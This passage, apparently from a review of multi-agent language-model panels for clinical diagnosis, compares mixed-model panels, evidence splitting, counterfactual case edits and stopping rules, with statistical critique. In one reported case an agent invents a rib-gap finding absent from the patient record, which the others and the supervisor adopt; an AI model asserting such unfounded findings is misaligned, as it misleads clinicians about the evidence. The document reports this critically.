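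An experiment outside medicine comes closest to counting changes in both directions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), panels of language models judged debates about scientific and technological developments and then discussed their verdicts. When the judges on a panel were similar, minorities that were right gave up their answer more often than minorities that were wrong adopted the right one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident beforehand. In panels of diverse judges, minorities that were wrong adopted the right answer more often than minorities that were right gave it up.

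## Does it matter who is on the panel and what each agent knows?

Consultation can correct an agent only if another agent knows better or prompts it to reconsider. Agents that share a model, instructions and a patient record tend to be wrong about the same patients, so they can correct few of one another's errors. Developers have tried to fix this by putting models from different companies on one panel, by giving agents different evidence, and by making agents test the evidence they share.

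### Agents that fail together

If three agents each diagnose 70% of patients correctly but always misdiagnose the same patients, consultation helps as little as voting, because whenever one agent is wrong, the others are too.

Real panels fall somewhere between agents that always err together and agents that err independently. In a simple model, the agents are all right or all wrong together for a fixed share of patients, and err independently for the rest. That share equals the correlation between any two agents' errors.

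| Correlation of errors | Majority vote right | Only one agent right | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 18.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 74.2% | 9.5% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0% | 30.0% |

Consultation is most likely to beat a vote on patients whom only one agent diagnoses correctly. When the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, there are half as many of these patients as when errors are independent, and six times as many whom every agent gets wrong. Discussion can still help when every agent is wrong, for example if one of them listed the right diagnosis second, but no agent argues for that diagnosis at the start. The same correlation also halves the number of correct two-to-one majorities that discussion could overturn, so consultation becomes less risky as well as less useful.

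Models from different companies should fail on the same cases less often than copies of one model, but their errors are far from independent. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kim, Garg and colleagues in which models from different providers made correlated errors at rates above 60%.

### Three companies' models on one panel

Yuan and colleagues tested whether combining models from different companies improves diagnosis. Using the MAC framework, they compared a panel of three doctor agents (OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet) with each model alone and with panels of three copies of the same model. All the doctor agents had the same general instructions, so differences in assigned specialty can't explain the results. A supervisor agent, normally o4-mini, steered the discussion and wrote the final list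 of diagnoses.

The table shows how often the correct diagnosis came first. MME, HMS and LIRICAL are sets of rare-disease cases from the RareBench benchmark, and DiagnosisArena consists of published case reports.

| Cases | Best single model | Best same-company panel | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (40) | 30.00% (Gemini) | 35.00% (Gemini and Claude tied) | 40.00% |
| HMS (88) | 47.73% (Gemini) | 47.73% (o4-mini) | 51.14% |
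| LIRICAL (370) | 36.24% (Gemini) | 33.79% (Gemini) | 35.69% |
| RareBench combined | 37.58% (Gemini) | 36.63% (Gemini) | 39.31% |
| DiagnosisArena (165) | 32.12% (o4-mini) | 35.76% (o4-mini) | 36.36% |

The mixed panel scored highest on every set except LIRICAL, the largest, but its margins were small. On DiagnosisArena it beat the o4-mini panel by one case, 60 to 59. The combined RareBench scores don't quite match the scores on the three sets. Weighting each set by its number of cases gives about 38.8% for the mixed panel and 37.8% for Gemini alone, a lead of about five cases in 500. Yuan and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

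Some of their other checks support the mixed panel. The model that judged the answers, o4-mini, was also a panel member and the supervisor, so they rescored the RareBench cases with a program that matches each diagnosis to the closest standardized disease name. The mixed panel then came first on all three sets, including LIRICAL. They also tried different supervisors on MME. The mixed panel got 16 cases right under o4-mini, 16 under Gemini and 17 under Claude, two to six more than the best same-company panel under each supervisor. But MME has only 40 cases, covering 17 diseases.

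Mixing models is perhaps more useful in practice than these margins suggest. Gemini was the best single model on RareBench, but it got only 20.00% right on DiagnosisArena, far behind o4-mini. A hospital that chose Gemini for its rare-disease results would have done badly on the DiagnosisArena cases. The mixed panel was first or close to first on both benchmarks, so it protected against choosing the wrong model.

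Adding copies of the same model was less reliable. Three Gemini agents did worse than one on LIRICAL (33.79% against 36.24%) and on HMS (43.18% against 47.73%). The single agent had the right diagnosis in its top ten for 62 of the 88 HMS cases, and the panel for 52. Yuan and colleagues think the agents reinforced one another's errors or together drifted away from a correct first idea.

The supervisor could also be responsible. The Gemini panel's supervisor was o4-mini, which produced the final list and may have dropped correct diagnoses from the doctors. A change of supervisor can make a large difference. On MME, a panel of three o4-mini doctors went from 6 correct first diagnoses to 13 when Gemini replaced o4-mini as supervisor.

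Yuan and colleagues also counted the cases that the mixed panel rescued and lost, using the whole list of ten diagnoses (five on DiagnosisArena) rather than only the first. On MME, the panel rescued 22.5% of cases and lost none compared with what they call the strongest single model. Those figures imply that this model found the diagnosis in 42.5% of cases, which was Claude's score, but Gemini scored higher, at 47.5%. On the other three sets, the panel lost between 6.8% and 14.1% of cases, which offset most of its rescues and left a net gain of only one to three points over the best single model.

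The study can't show that the conversation produced these gains, because no arm pooled the three models' independent answers. Merging their lists might have captured much of the benefit. On MME, Gemini alone had the right diagnosis in its top ten for 19 cases and Claude alone for 17. The published overlap implies that together they found 23, while the mixed panel found 26. This comparison favors merging, because a merged list could have up to 20 entries and a system would still have to choose ten. Still, it suggests that over half of the panel's seven-case lead over Gemini could have been achieved without discussion.

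In one of the two cases that Yuan and colleagues describe in detail, the panel did something a vote couldn't do. The patient had a small jaw with a cleft palate, a high palate and an abnormally shaped chest. The correct diagnosis was cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, a rare disorder that also causes gaps in the ribs. None of the three models alone ranked it higher than seventh. In the panel, o4-mini missed it at first, but Gemini and Claude ranked it third. The supervisor then suggested favoring syndromes in which the chest abnormality is a core feature, and o4-mini moved it to first place, where it stayed.

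The agents' reasoning was less sound than their answer. After the syndrome was ranked first, the Gemini agent described "multiple posterior rib gaps" as a pivotal finding in this patient. The agents had received only the phrase "abnormal thorax morphology". Nobody had reported rib gaps in the patient earlier in the printed transcript, although Gemini had mentioned them as a typical feature of the syndrome. Claude accepted the finding, and the supervisor cited it as a basis for the final consensus. A clinician reading that summary would think the patient's record was much more conclusive than it was.

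In the other case, diversity did harm. The patient had focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters, and o4-mini ranked it first. Gemini and Claude favored metabolic and hormonal diseases. Gemini moved the correct diagnosis to sixth, Claude left it out, and o4-mini then dropped it too. A panel of three o4-mini agents kept it first throughout. A majority vote among the three companies' models would also have missed it, since neither Gemini nor Claude found it when working alone.

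### Giving the agents different evidence

Agents can also differ in what they have read. Li, Tao and colleagues tested this on forecasting, not diagnosis. They used 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, each with up to 30 documents gathered before the outcome was known. Three agents, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, shared the most relevant half of the documents, and the system divided the rest among them. With 30 documents, each agent read the 15 shared ones and five that no other agent had.

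The agents first made forecasts alone. In a consultation round, they read one another's forecasts and reasons, but not the private documents, and forecast again. The system then averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to those closer to 0% or 100%. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

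| Evidence and exchange | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Split evidence, no consultation | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Split evidence, one round | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Split evidence, two rounds | 0.196 | 75.7% |
| All evidence shared, one round | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Split evidence, one round without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |

(The paper counts the independent forecasts as a round, so its totals are one higher.)

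The clearest result is that sharing reasons helped. When agents exchanged only their forecasts, they did slightly worse than when they didn't consult at all. When they also shared their reasons, accuracy was 7.5 points higher. This makes sense because an explanation can include information from a document that a probability alone leaves out.

The case for splitting the evidence is weaker. The split panel beat the panel that shared everything by 0.015 on the Brier score. But when Li and colleagues repeated the split setting three times, its score after consultation averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, which is close to the other panel's 0.193. The split panel's advantage could therefore be chance, and so could the loss from a second round. Consultation still improved the average score in the repeated runs, from 0.208 to 0.189 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.184 to 0.163 with DeepSeek-V3.2,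 but by only 0.005 with Llama-4-Scout.

Li and colleagues also derive how splitting should affect correlated errors. They assume that an agent's error is a weighted sum of an error from the shared evidence and an independent error from its private evidence. If p is the shared fraction, S the variance of the shared error and T the variance of the private one, the correlation between two agents' errors is

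r = p²S / (p²S + (1 − p)²T)

The value of r is 0.5 when half the evidence is shared and the variances are equal, and 1 when all the evidence is shared. Under the formula, then, agents that read the same documents always make the same error, which real agents don't. The formula also doesn't account for what an agent loses by reading less, though that loss seems to have been small in this experiment. The split panel was right 74.1% of the time before any exchange, compared with 69.6% for a method that combined repeated answers from one agent using all the documents.

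The loss could be larger in medicine, where a diagnosis often depends on a combination of findings. In the hip-operation example, agent B predicted kidney injury because the patient had low urine output and was taking ibuprofen. If one agent had the fluid chart and another the drug chart, neither would see the combination, and the exchange would help only if one of them mentioned the right item. Consultation would then look valuable partly because splitting the record had made the independent assessments worse. A clinical test should therefore compare a panel with split records against pooled agents that each read the whole record, as well as against the panel's own round 0.

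In some hospital systems, the agents may already have different information, for instance if only one of them can interpret images. Exchanging reasons then lets each agent pass on findings that the others lack. In the kidney study, no agent had findings that the others lacked.

### Testing the evidence

Agents with the same record can still produce new information by testing how much a diagnosis depends on each finding. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, specialist agents do this by editing the case. An agent selects findings that support a diagnosis and negates, removes, replaces, weakens or strengthens them, or inserts a new one. The system then compares the model's probability for the diagnosis before and after the edit:

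gap = probability with the original case − probability with the edited case

Suppose an agent gives the woman with the hip operation a 70% probability of kidney injury, but only 40% when her case is edited to say she takes no ibuprofen. The difference of 30 percentage points shows that the ibuprofen strongly affects the agent's prediction. In their discussion, the agents use these differences to defend or challenge a diagnosis.

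In one of the study's cases, a man developed fluid in the lungs after surgery for a brain hemorrhage. The pulmonologist agent first diagnosed acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The neurosurgeon agent and an independent clinician agent pointed to the brain injury and the order in which the symptoms appeared. The pulmonologist agent then changed its diagnosis to neurogenic pulmonary edema, in which a brain injury causes the fluid. Some disagreement remained, but the judge agent chose that diagnosis, which was correct.

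The researchers tested seven models on three datasets, using 80 to 100 cases from each. The method had the highest average accuracy with every model, ahead of other panels and of a vote over three answers from one agent. The reported improvement over one agent reasoning step by step was 13.2% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 2.2% for m1, a small medical model that already did well alone. The panels made far more model calls than the three-answer vote, so the two weren't compared at equal compute.

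To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on 30 cases, using Llama. Removing the case edits lowered accuracy the most, from 43.3% (13 correct answers) to 23.3% (7). Removing the multi-round discussion lowered it less, so testing the evidence may have contributed more than the conversation did. But the edits made a net difference of only six cases. An exact test would give a p-value of 0.03 if they helped in six cases and hurt in none, and 0.07 if they helped in seven and hurt in one.

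The agents changed wrong diagnoses to correct ones more often than the reverse. The paper reports correction rates of 32.3%, 12.5% and 12.0% on the three datasets. These are apparently shares of the diagnoses that changed, since agents rarely changed their diagnoses on the dataset with the highest rate. The paper doesn't separate corrections prompted by an edit to the case from those prompted by another agent's opinion. The ablation also doesn't test a single agent that edits the case and reconsiders alone, so it doesn't show whether the method needs a panel.

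A large gap shows that the model relies on a finding, but that finding may not be medically important. A model that wrongly treats an incidental finding as decisive will also become less confident when an edit removes it. The gap can help expose such a mistake to colleagues, but they still have to recognize it. Calculating the gap also requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

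### One model in five roles

Microsoft's MAI-DxO includes a challenger assigned to look for evidence against the leading diagnosis. *Science* published a paper on the system in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases and 80% of a separate set from emergency departments. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on more than 300 unusual cases. The tests were simulations, and Microsoft has not yet shown that the system improves patients' outcomes.

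In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues had one model play all five doctors and order tests as it went, so the 83% doesn't measure consultation after independent assessment. A more accurate diagnosis may reflect better questions and a fuller record, even if no simulated doctor persuaded another.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working alone, settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. The simulated panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitizer, which the patient admitted, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

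Nori and colleagues' results also distinguish the effect of the five roles from the effect of pooling. All three systems in the table used o3 on the same 304 cases, and the costs are for visits and tests.

| System | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in five roles | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several five-role runs, combined by a further panel | 85.5% | $7,184 |

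The five roles raised accuracy by 3.3 points, or about ten cases, which was not statistically significant. The stronger result was a drop in cost of about 40%. Running several simulated panels separately and having another panel choose among their answers added a further 3.6 points, and the accuracy gain over o3 alone became significant only with this step. So although the system is best known for its internal debate, at least half of the gain came from pooling complete, independent attempts.

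Weaker models gained more. The roles raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and the gains were significant for all the models tested except o3 and o4-mini. Some of the gain may come from clearer instructions, since the models working alone had only a short prompt, while the five-role prompt included instructions to keep a ranked list of hypotheses and choose tests that would distinguish between them.

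It is hard to say how much the challenger contributes, because none of the five versions that Nori and colleagues tested removes only the challenger. They did read through cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed, and found that the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed direction, while o3 tended to stick with its first impression. In a transcript they print, the panel's leading diagnosis for a woman with breathlessness was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. The challenger raised Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood cancer, but agreed to a cheap blood test for IgG4 first. The challenger had named the right alternative to consider, but it moved to first place only after the test came back normal.

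In MAI-DxO, the challenger can propose a test that would prove the leading diagnosis wrong, and the panel can drop the objection if the result doesn't support it. Almasoud's panel could only argue about a fixed record. This difference may be why the challenger did no visible harm in MAI-DxO, while Almasoud's panel with a compulsory critic did much worse than a single agent.

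## Can the change in average precision tell a panel when to stop?

The kidney panel stopped consulting after one round because its average precision (AP) had risen by less than a set amount. Gordon and colleagues call this procedure "smart rounds". They wanted the agents to reach consensus in as few rounds as possible without losing performance. As an algorithm, the rule has three steps:

1. Every agent assesses every patient alone. The system pools the answers, and an evaluator calculates AP. Call this score O.
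2. The agents consult for one round about every patient. The system pools the revised answers, and the evaluator calculates AP again. Call this score P.
3. If P − O is less than a threshold Q, stop. Otherwise, P becomes the new O, and the agents return to step 2.

(The paper defines O and P only for rounds 0 and 1. Comparing each later round with the one before it is the natural reading, but the panel never got that far.)

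In the main condition, the headline score rose from 0.161 to 0.195. This gain of 0.034 was below the threshold of 0.040, so the panel stopped. The table shows the change in AP after one round in all four conditions, under each way of counting the votes.

| Condition | Majority vote | Precision-weighted | Recall-weighted | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | −0.012 | +0.063 | +0.005 | +0.034 |
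| Structure and retrieval | −0.008 | +0.022 | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Retrieval only | −0.005 | +0.047 | +0.016 | +0.032 |
| Neither | +0.006 | +0.006 | +0.001 | +0.003 |

The other three panels would also have stopped after one round by the headline score, so the study has no example of a panel that passed the test and went on to a second round. With a threshold of 0.030, two of the four would have continued. Gordon and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.040.

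This threshold is demanding for these data. Random flagging has an average precision of 0.131, and the main panel began only 0.030 above that. To continue, the panel had to raise this margin to at least 0.070 in one round. The margin reached 0.064, so the panel had to stop even though the margin had more than doubled.

Gordon and colleagues take a small gain to mean that the agents have got nearly all they can from the global structure, the ranked list of risk factors in their instructions. That interpretation fits poorly here, because the panel had just doubled its margin over guessing. Stopping may still have been sensible, since most of the gain came from one failed agent recovering, which can happen only once, but the change in AP doesn't show where a gain came from.

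### The rule needs answers that nobody has yet

To calculate AP, an evaluator needs a group of patients and their true diagnoses. In the invented example of the woman who had a hip operation, the hospital won't know for up to 48 hours whether she will develop a kidney injury. Even then, her case alone would be useless for the rule. If she develops the injury, scikit-learn gives an AP of 1 whatever the panel predicted, because a list of one patient can't be in the wrong order. If she doesn't, there are no positive cases and recall is undefined.

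The rule therefore can only use past patients to set the number of rounds for a whole system, not to end the discussion of one patient. The system then runs that many rounds for every patient, whether the case is easy or difficult.

It also matters which past patients the evaluator uses. The kidney study based its stopping decision on scores of 0.161 and 0.195, both measured on the test patients. The true diagnoses of those patients therefore helped decide how long the panel discussed them. This did little harm here because the panel stopped at the first opportunity. If the panel had several rounds to choose from, choosing this way would make its final score higher than its performance on new patients.

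### Stopping and choosing an answer are different decisions

A gain of 0.034 and a loss of 0.012 both fall below the threshold, so the rule ends the consultation in either case. After a loss, the hospital should go back to the earlier answers, but after a small gain it should keep the new ones if the improvement justified the consultation. The rule doesn't specify which round's answers to use, and Gordon and colleagues present the round 1 scores as the system's result. A hospital that did the same with the majority vote would be using answers that scored lower than the ones it had before the consultation.

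Whether to stop also depends on the voting rule. In the main condition, the precision-weighted vote's score rose by 0.063, enough for a second round. The recall-weighted vote's score rose by only 0.005, which would have ended the consultation, and the majority vote's score fell. The developer should score the vote that the hospital will use, and choose it before seeing the results. The headline score is unsuitable because it can't produce a decision about a patient.

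The rule is also based on only one round at a time. If AP rose by 0.030 in each of four rounds, the total gain would be 0.120, but the panel would stop after the first. It would also stop if the first round didn't raise AP, even if a second would have. This could happen if the agents needed one round to find out where they disagreed and another to resolve it.

Developers of neural networks face a similar problem when they decide how long to train. They usually measure performance on separate validation data, continue for a set number of steps after the last improvement, and then go back to the best version. Two of the panels described below include a small neural network, which their developers trained in roughly this way, stopping after 10 passes through the data without improvement. Ten extra consultation rounds would be expensive, but one or two would show whether a first round without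 improvement was misleading.

### How much of a change is noise?

A different sample of patients would have given a different AP. Gordon and colleagues report no margin of error, but their published rates allow a rough estimate. The calculation below is not theirs. It uses the formula for a yes-or-no vote:

AP = prevalence + recall × (precision − prevalence)

Suppose a vote has a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.25, close to the figures for the working votes in the main condition. It then finds about 155 of the 258 test patients with the injury and raises about 620 flags in total. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, follows in three steps:

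- Recall is a share of 258 patients, so its standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 258) = 0.030. An error in recall changes AP by 0.25 − 0.131 = 0.119 times as much, which is 0.0036.
- Precision is a share of 620 flags, so its standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 620) = 0.017. An error in precision changes AP by 0.60 times as much, which is 0.0104.
- Together, they give √(0.0036² + 0.0104²) = 0.011.

This calculation treats recall and precision as independent, although both depend on how many cases the panel finds. A fuller calculation from the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections) gives a standard error of 0.010 if the number of patients with the injury is the same in every sample, and 0.015 if it varies. With a standard error of 0.011, a 95% interval extends about 0.022 on either side of the score.

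Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, recommend a simpler formula, √(AP × (1 − AP) / n), where n is the number of patients with the condition. For an AP of 0.195 and 258 such patients, it gives 0.025, more than twice as much. They developed it for models that give each patient a continuous risk score, and it seems to work well for those. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ColaCare*, measured the error of such a system by repeatedly resampling its test patients. On the three datasets where it predicted deaths, the error was 4.9, 3.0 and 6.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the formula gives 4.6, 3.0 and 6.4.

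Average precision probably varies less for a yes-or-no vote than for continuous scores, because the vote doesn't rank the patients it flags. With continuous scores, precision at low recall depends on a handful of the highest-ranked patients and can change a lot from one sample to another. The kidney panel's vote flagged hundreds of patients at once, so its standard error is likely to be closer to 0.011 than to 0.025.

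Neither figure is the error of the change between two rounds. If the rounds had used different patients, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.011 = 0.016. But both rounds used the same patients. If a sample happens to contain many easy cases, both scores rise and the difference between them hardly moves. How much of the error cancels out depends on the correlation between the two scores:

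| Correlation between the rounds' scores | Standard error of the change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | ±0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | ±0.022 |
| 0.8 | 0.007 | ±0.014 |

The majority vote's fall of 0.012 is within the margin in every row. A fall of that size would be distinguishable from chance only if the correlation were above about 0.85. The headline gain missed the threshold by only 0.006, so the panel could well have gone on to a second round with another sample of patients from the same hospital.

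The published totals aren't enough to calculate the correlation, because it depends on how each patient's answer changed. Someone with the individual answers can avoid the problem by resampling patients and keeping each patient's answers from both rounds together. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the test patients, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the difference between the two rounds' APs. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Boyd and colleagues recommend sampling patients with and without the condition separately, so that the prevalence stays the same.

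They also prefer their formula to resampling for calculating an interval for a single score. But the formula can't account for two rounds that share patients, so it doesn't help a panel decide when to stop. Resampling doesn't capture how a language model's answers can vary when it runs again on the same record. Only repeated runs of the panel can measure that variation.

### A version that would work

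The change in AP can still guide the choice of a number of rounds if the developer makes that choice in advance, on patients set aside for it. A sound procedure would be:

1. Before running anything, choose the vote, the largest number of rounds to consider, and the gain in AP that would justify the cost of one round.
2. Run every validation patient through all the rounds and save the answers from each, including round 0.
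3. Calculate AP for each round and subtract the cost of the rounds so far. Choose the round with the highest result.
4. Use paired resampling to get an interval for that round's advantage over round 0, after costs. If the interval includes zero, skip the consultation and use the vote on the independent answers.
5. Fix the number of rounds, run the system once on new patients, and report the scores for round 0 and the chosen round.

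The invented scores below show how this differs from smart rounds. The developer considers a round worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.005 to the score.

| Round | AP on validation patients | AP after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 0.221 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.219 | 0.204 |

Smart rounds would stop after round 1 with any threshold above 0.003 and give the hospital a result that isn't worth its cost. The revised procedure chooses round 2, which is 0.011 better than round 0 after subtracting costs.

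Whether that 0.011 is reliable depends on the number of patients. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, as in the last row of the previous table, a margin of ±0.010 requires about 480 patients with the injury. At the kidney study's prevalence, that is about 3,700 patients in total, nearly twice as many as in its test set. A hospital with a few hundred past patients can't expect to detect such a small difference between two rounds and three.

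The final check on new patients is necessary because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If five rounds are equally good, and their scores each have a standard error of 0.011 and a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the highest score will be about 0.006 above its true value on average. That is more than the gain needed to justify a round in this example.

Gordon and colleagues would have needed a separate group of patients for this, perhaps set aside from the 9,176 training patients before they fine-tuned the models. They had already used the 1,966 patients in their validation set to build the global structure, so the panel would probably have performed better on those patients than on new ones.

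The time and money a round takes are hard to weigh against a change in AP, because AP has no natural conversion into minutes or dollars. In the kidney study's main condition, the slowest answer in round 1 took just over three minutes, which hardly matters for a prediction about the next 48 hours. Wang and colleagues put the computing cost of an entire consultation at about 1.3 cents per patient. When a round takes so little time and money, its main drawback may be the risk of making the diagnosis worse, which AP already reflects. Where delay or computing does matter, a developer could use net benefit instead of AP, since it already weighs false alarms against cases found.

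### What happened when researchers tried several rounds

*D2MDT* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs a panel for different numbers of rounds and compares the scores, the part of this procedure that smart rounds leaves out. The panel predicts whether patients in intensive care will die in hospital. It has three doctor agents and a leader, all running on the small model Qwen3-8B. Each doctor starts with a risk estimate from a different conventional prediction model and a summary of the measurements that most influenced that estimate. The doctors assess the patient from the viewpoints of different hospital departments, and the leader combines their opinions in a report. In later rounds, the doctors read only a short summary of what the panel has settled and what is still in dispute. A small neural network then combines the final report with the three prediction models' internal representations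 of the patient to produce a risk score.

Liang and colleagues varied the maximum number of rounds and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which AP approximates. On MIMIC-III, the database behind the kidney study, AUPRC rose steadily as they allowed more rounds. On the newer MIMIC-IV, it peaked at three rounds and then fell. They chose three for both databases to balance performance and cost. If the gains from each added round on MIMIC-III were small, smart rounds would have stopped the consultation while AUPRC was still rising.

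With a maximum of three rounds, AUPRC was 53.72 ± 4.67 on MIMIC-III and 65.31 ± 4.41 on MIMIC-IV, on a 100-point scale. The test sets had roughly 740 and 1,060 patients. The errors don't apply directly to the difference between three rounds and four, for the same reason as in the kidney study. But they are large enough that the peak on MIMIC-IV could be due to chance, and the paper gives no paired intervals to rule this out. It also doesn't state whether the rounds were compared on validation or test patients.

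Liang and colleagues suggest that scores fell because long discussions add redundant text, which makes the agents' decisions worse. Another of their experiments, in which the doctor agents read more of the earlier discussion instead of short summaries, gives some reason to doubt this. On MIMIC-III, second-round prompts grew from 7,345 to 11,875 tokens, but AUPRC fell only from 53.72 to 53.36. On MIMIC-IV, they grew from 6,535 to 9,178 tokens, and AUPRC fell from 65.31 to 65.15. The extra text did very little harm in this test, though it might do more after five or six rounds.

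One of the paper's printed cases shows how much the stopping point can matter for a patient. The leader's first report put the risk of death as low. In round 1, two doctors agreed, but the third objected that the patient had serious metabolic problems and ranked among the top 30% of intensive-care patients for risk. The leader then changed the assessment to high risk, and all three doctors accepted it in round 2. The paper doesn't report whether the patient died, so the case doesn't show whether the final assessment was correct.

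Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026) also settled on three rounds in *Evidence, Logic, and Compliance*, but for a different task. Their panel decides which hospital department should take over a patient's care, choosing from four options. Four agents each read a different part of the record: the outpatient notes, laboratory results, imaging reports or pathology reports. Each draws a graph that links its findings to a recommendation. In every round, the agents read one another's graphs and update their own. An expert agent then chooses the department using referral guidelines.

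Peng and colleagues ran one to five rounds with four underlying models, using records from 952 patients at one hospital. Performance rose from round 1 to round 3 with all four models. With DeepSeek-V3, the best of them, the F1 score peaked at 95.3% in round 3 and then stayed level or fell slightly. If F1 behaves roughly like a percentage of patients, its 95% margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the slight falls after round 3 could be due to chance.

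The rise up to round 3 is easier to believe because it appeared with all four models. It also makes sense because these agents, unlike those in the kidney study, start with different information. Merging their first graphs without any exchange lowered F1 by 6.1 points.

Peng and colleagues conclude from the F1 score that the graphs have converged by round 3. But the score can stay level while the agents are still changing their graphs, or because the panel lacks knowledge it needs. In one of their cases, a pathology report described cells with a "hobnail" appearance, which can be a sign of cancer. The panel treated the patient's illness as pneumonia, a mistake the researchers attribute to missing expertise. Another exchange among the same agents would probably not have corrected it.

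The paper doesn't describe a separate validation set. The researchers chose three rounds based on the 95.3% score and reported the same score for the finished system, so that figure is probably a little too high.

In ColaCare, an earlier panel by Wang and colleagues that Liang and colleagues used as a comparison, three doctor agents respond to a joint report. The discussion ends when they all agree, when the lead agent decides that the remaining objections don't justify another round, or after three rounds. Wang and colleagues did not test other limits on the number of rounds. For predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, AUPRC was 54.05 ± 4.88 with the consultation and 50.63 ± 5.02 without it.

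That comparison may overstate the benefit of consultation. Averaging the predictions of the three conventional models, with no language model involved, scored 53.59, about half a point below the consultation. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other prediction models, the panel scored 0.7 points above the simple average for deaths and 0.45 points below it for readmissions. A developer should check whether consultation improves on a simple average before deciding how many rounds to run.

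| Study | Task | Rounds compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Kidney injury, MIMIC-III | 0 and 1 | Headline AP rose by 0.034, and the panel stopped |
| Liang and colleagues | Death in hospital, MIMIC-III | Several maximums | AUPRC kept rising, and they chose three |
| Liang and colleagues | Death in hospital, MIMIC-IV | Several maximums | AUPRC peaked at three |
| Peng and colleagues | Choice of department | 1 to 5 | F1 peaked at three |
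| Wang and colleagues | Death in hospital, MIMIC-IV | With and without consultation | Maximum of three, set in advance |

### Why the best number doesn't transfer

Three rounds appears often in the table, but this is weak evidence that it is the right limit in general. In one case the developers never tested it against other limits, and in another they chose it although the score was still rising. Where three rounds did score best, the limits just above and below it scored almost as well, or the errors were large.

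The clearest warning comes from Liang and colleagues, who tested the same system on the same task with two versions of one intensive-care database and got curves with different shapes. The best number of rounds may really differ between the two groups of patients, or it may be the same and the samples were too small to find it. Either way, a hospital can't assume that the number from a published study holds for its own patients.

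"Three rounds" also means different things in different systems. In the referral study, it is the number of exchanges the agents had. In D2MDT and ColaCare, it is a limit, and a panel stops earlier if it agrees. Raising that limit from three to four therefore affects only the patients the panel still disagrees about after round 3.

When ColaCare predicted deaths in MIMIC-IV, most patients probably had only one round of discussion, so the limit of three rarely mattered. The system averaged 8.6 model requests per patient, and the first reviews, the joint report, one round of responses and the lead agent's decision account for eight of those. It averaged 10.4 requests for patients with COVID-19 and 11.9 for patients with end-stage kidney disease, which suggests that more of those discussions went to a second round.

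Changing the model can have a similar effect even when the cases stay the same. In *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from simulated multidisciplinary teams, agents in different roles reviewed a shared report until they all accepted it. Across 3,040 combinations of case, model and report format, they all accepted the report at the first review in 39.6%, by the end of round 2 in 84.7%, and eventually in 97.8%. With GPT-5.6-Sol, the agents accepted most reports immediately. With Qwen3.5-27B, every role objected at first, but the agents eventually agreed in almost every case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed fewer rounds for structured reports than for free text, although the average number of rounds across all models was slightly higher for structured reports.

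These figures count the rounds needed for agreement, which can come before or after the panel reaches its most accurate answer. But they show that a limit of one round would hardly affect discussions with some models and would cut short nearly all discussions with others. A hospital that replaces its panel's model, or even changes the format of the reports, should therefore choose the number of rounds again.

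## How can a panel decide to stop on a single patient?

Average precision can only set the number of rounds for a whole system. Nobody knows the true diagnosis while a panel is discussing a patient, so a rule for stopping on that patient has to rely on the agents' answers, stated probabilities and arguments.

A stopping rule often has to determine whether the panel's answer is good enough to act on or whether a clinician should see the patient. This is harder than determining whether the panel should keep talking. A panel may have nothing more to say about a patient whose diagnosis is still uncertain, so the end of the discussion doesn't necessarily mean the answer is safe.

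### Stopping when the agents agree

The simplest rule is to stop when enough agents give the same answer. Many systems require unanimity. The panel that read hospital notes for Lee and colleagues needed four of five agents (80%) to agree, and the aortic dissection panel needed risk estimates within 0.1 of each other. Some systems also let a supervising agent overrule the remaining objections. In *AI Consilium*, the review of a shared report ends when every role accepts it, when a moderator decides that the objections don't require substantive changes, when a revision repeats an earlier version, or after five rounds.

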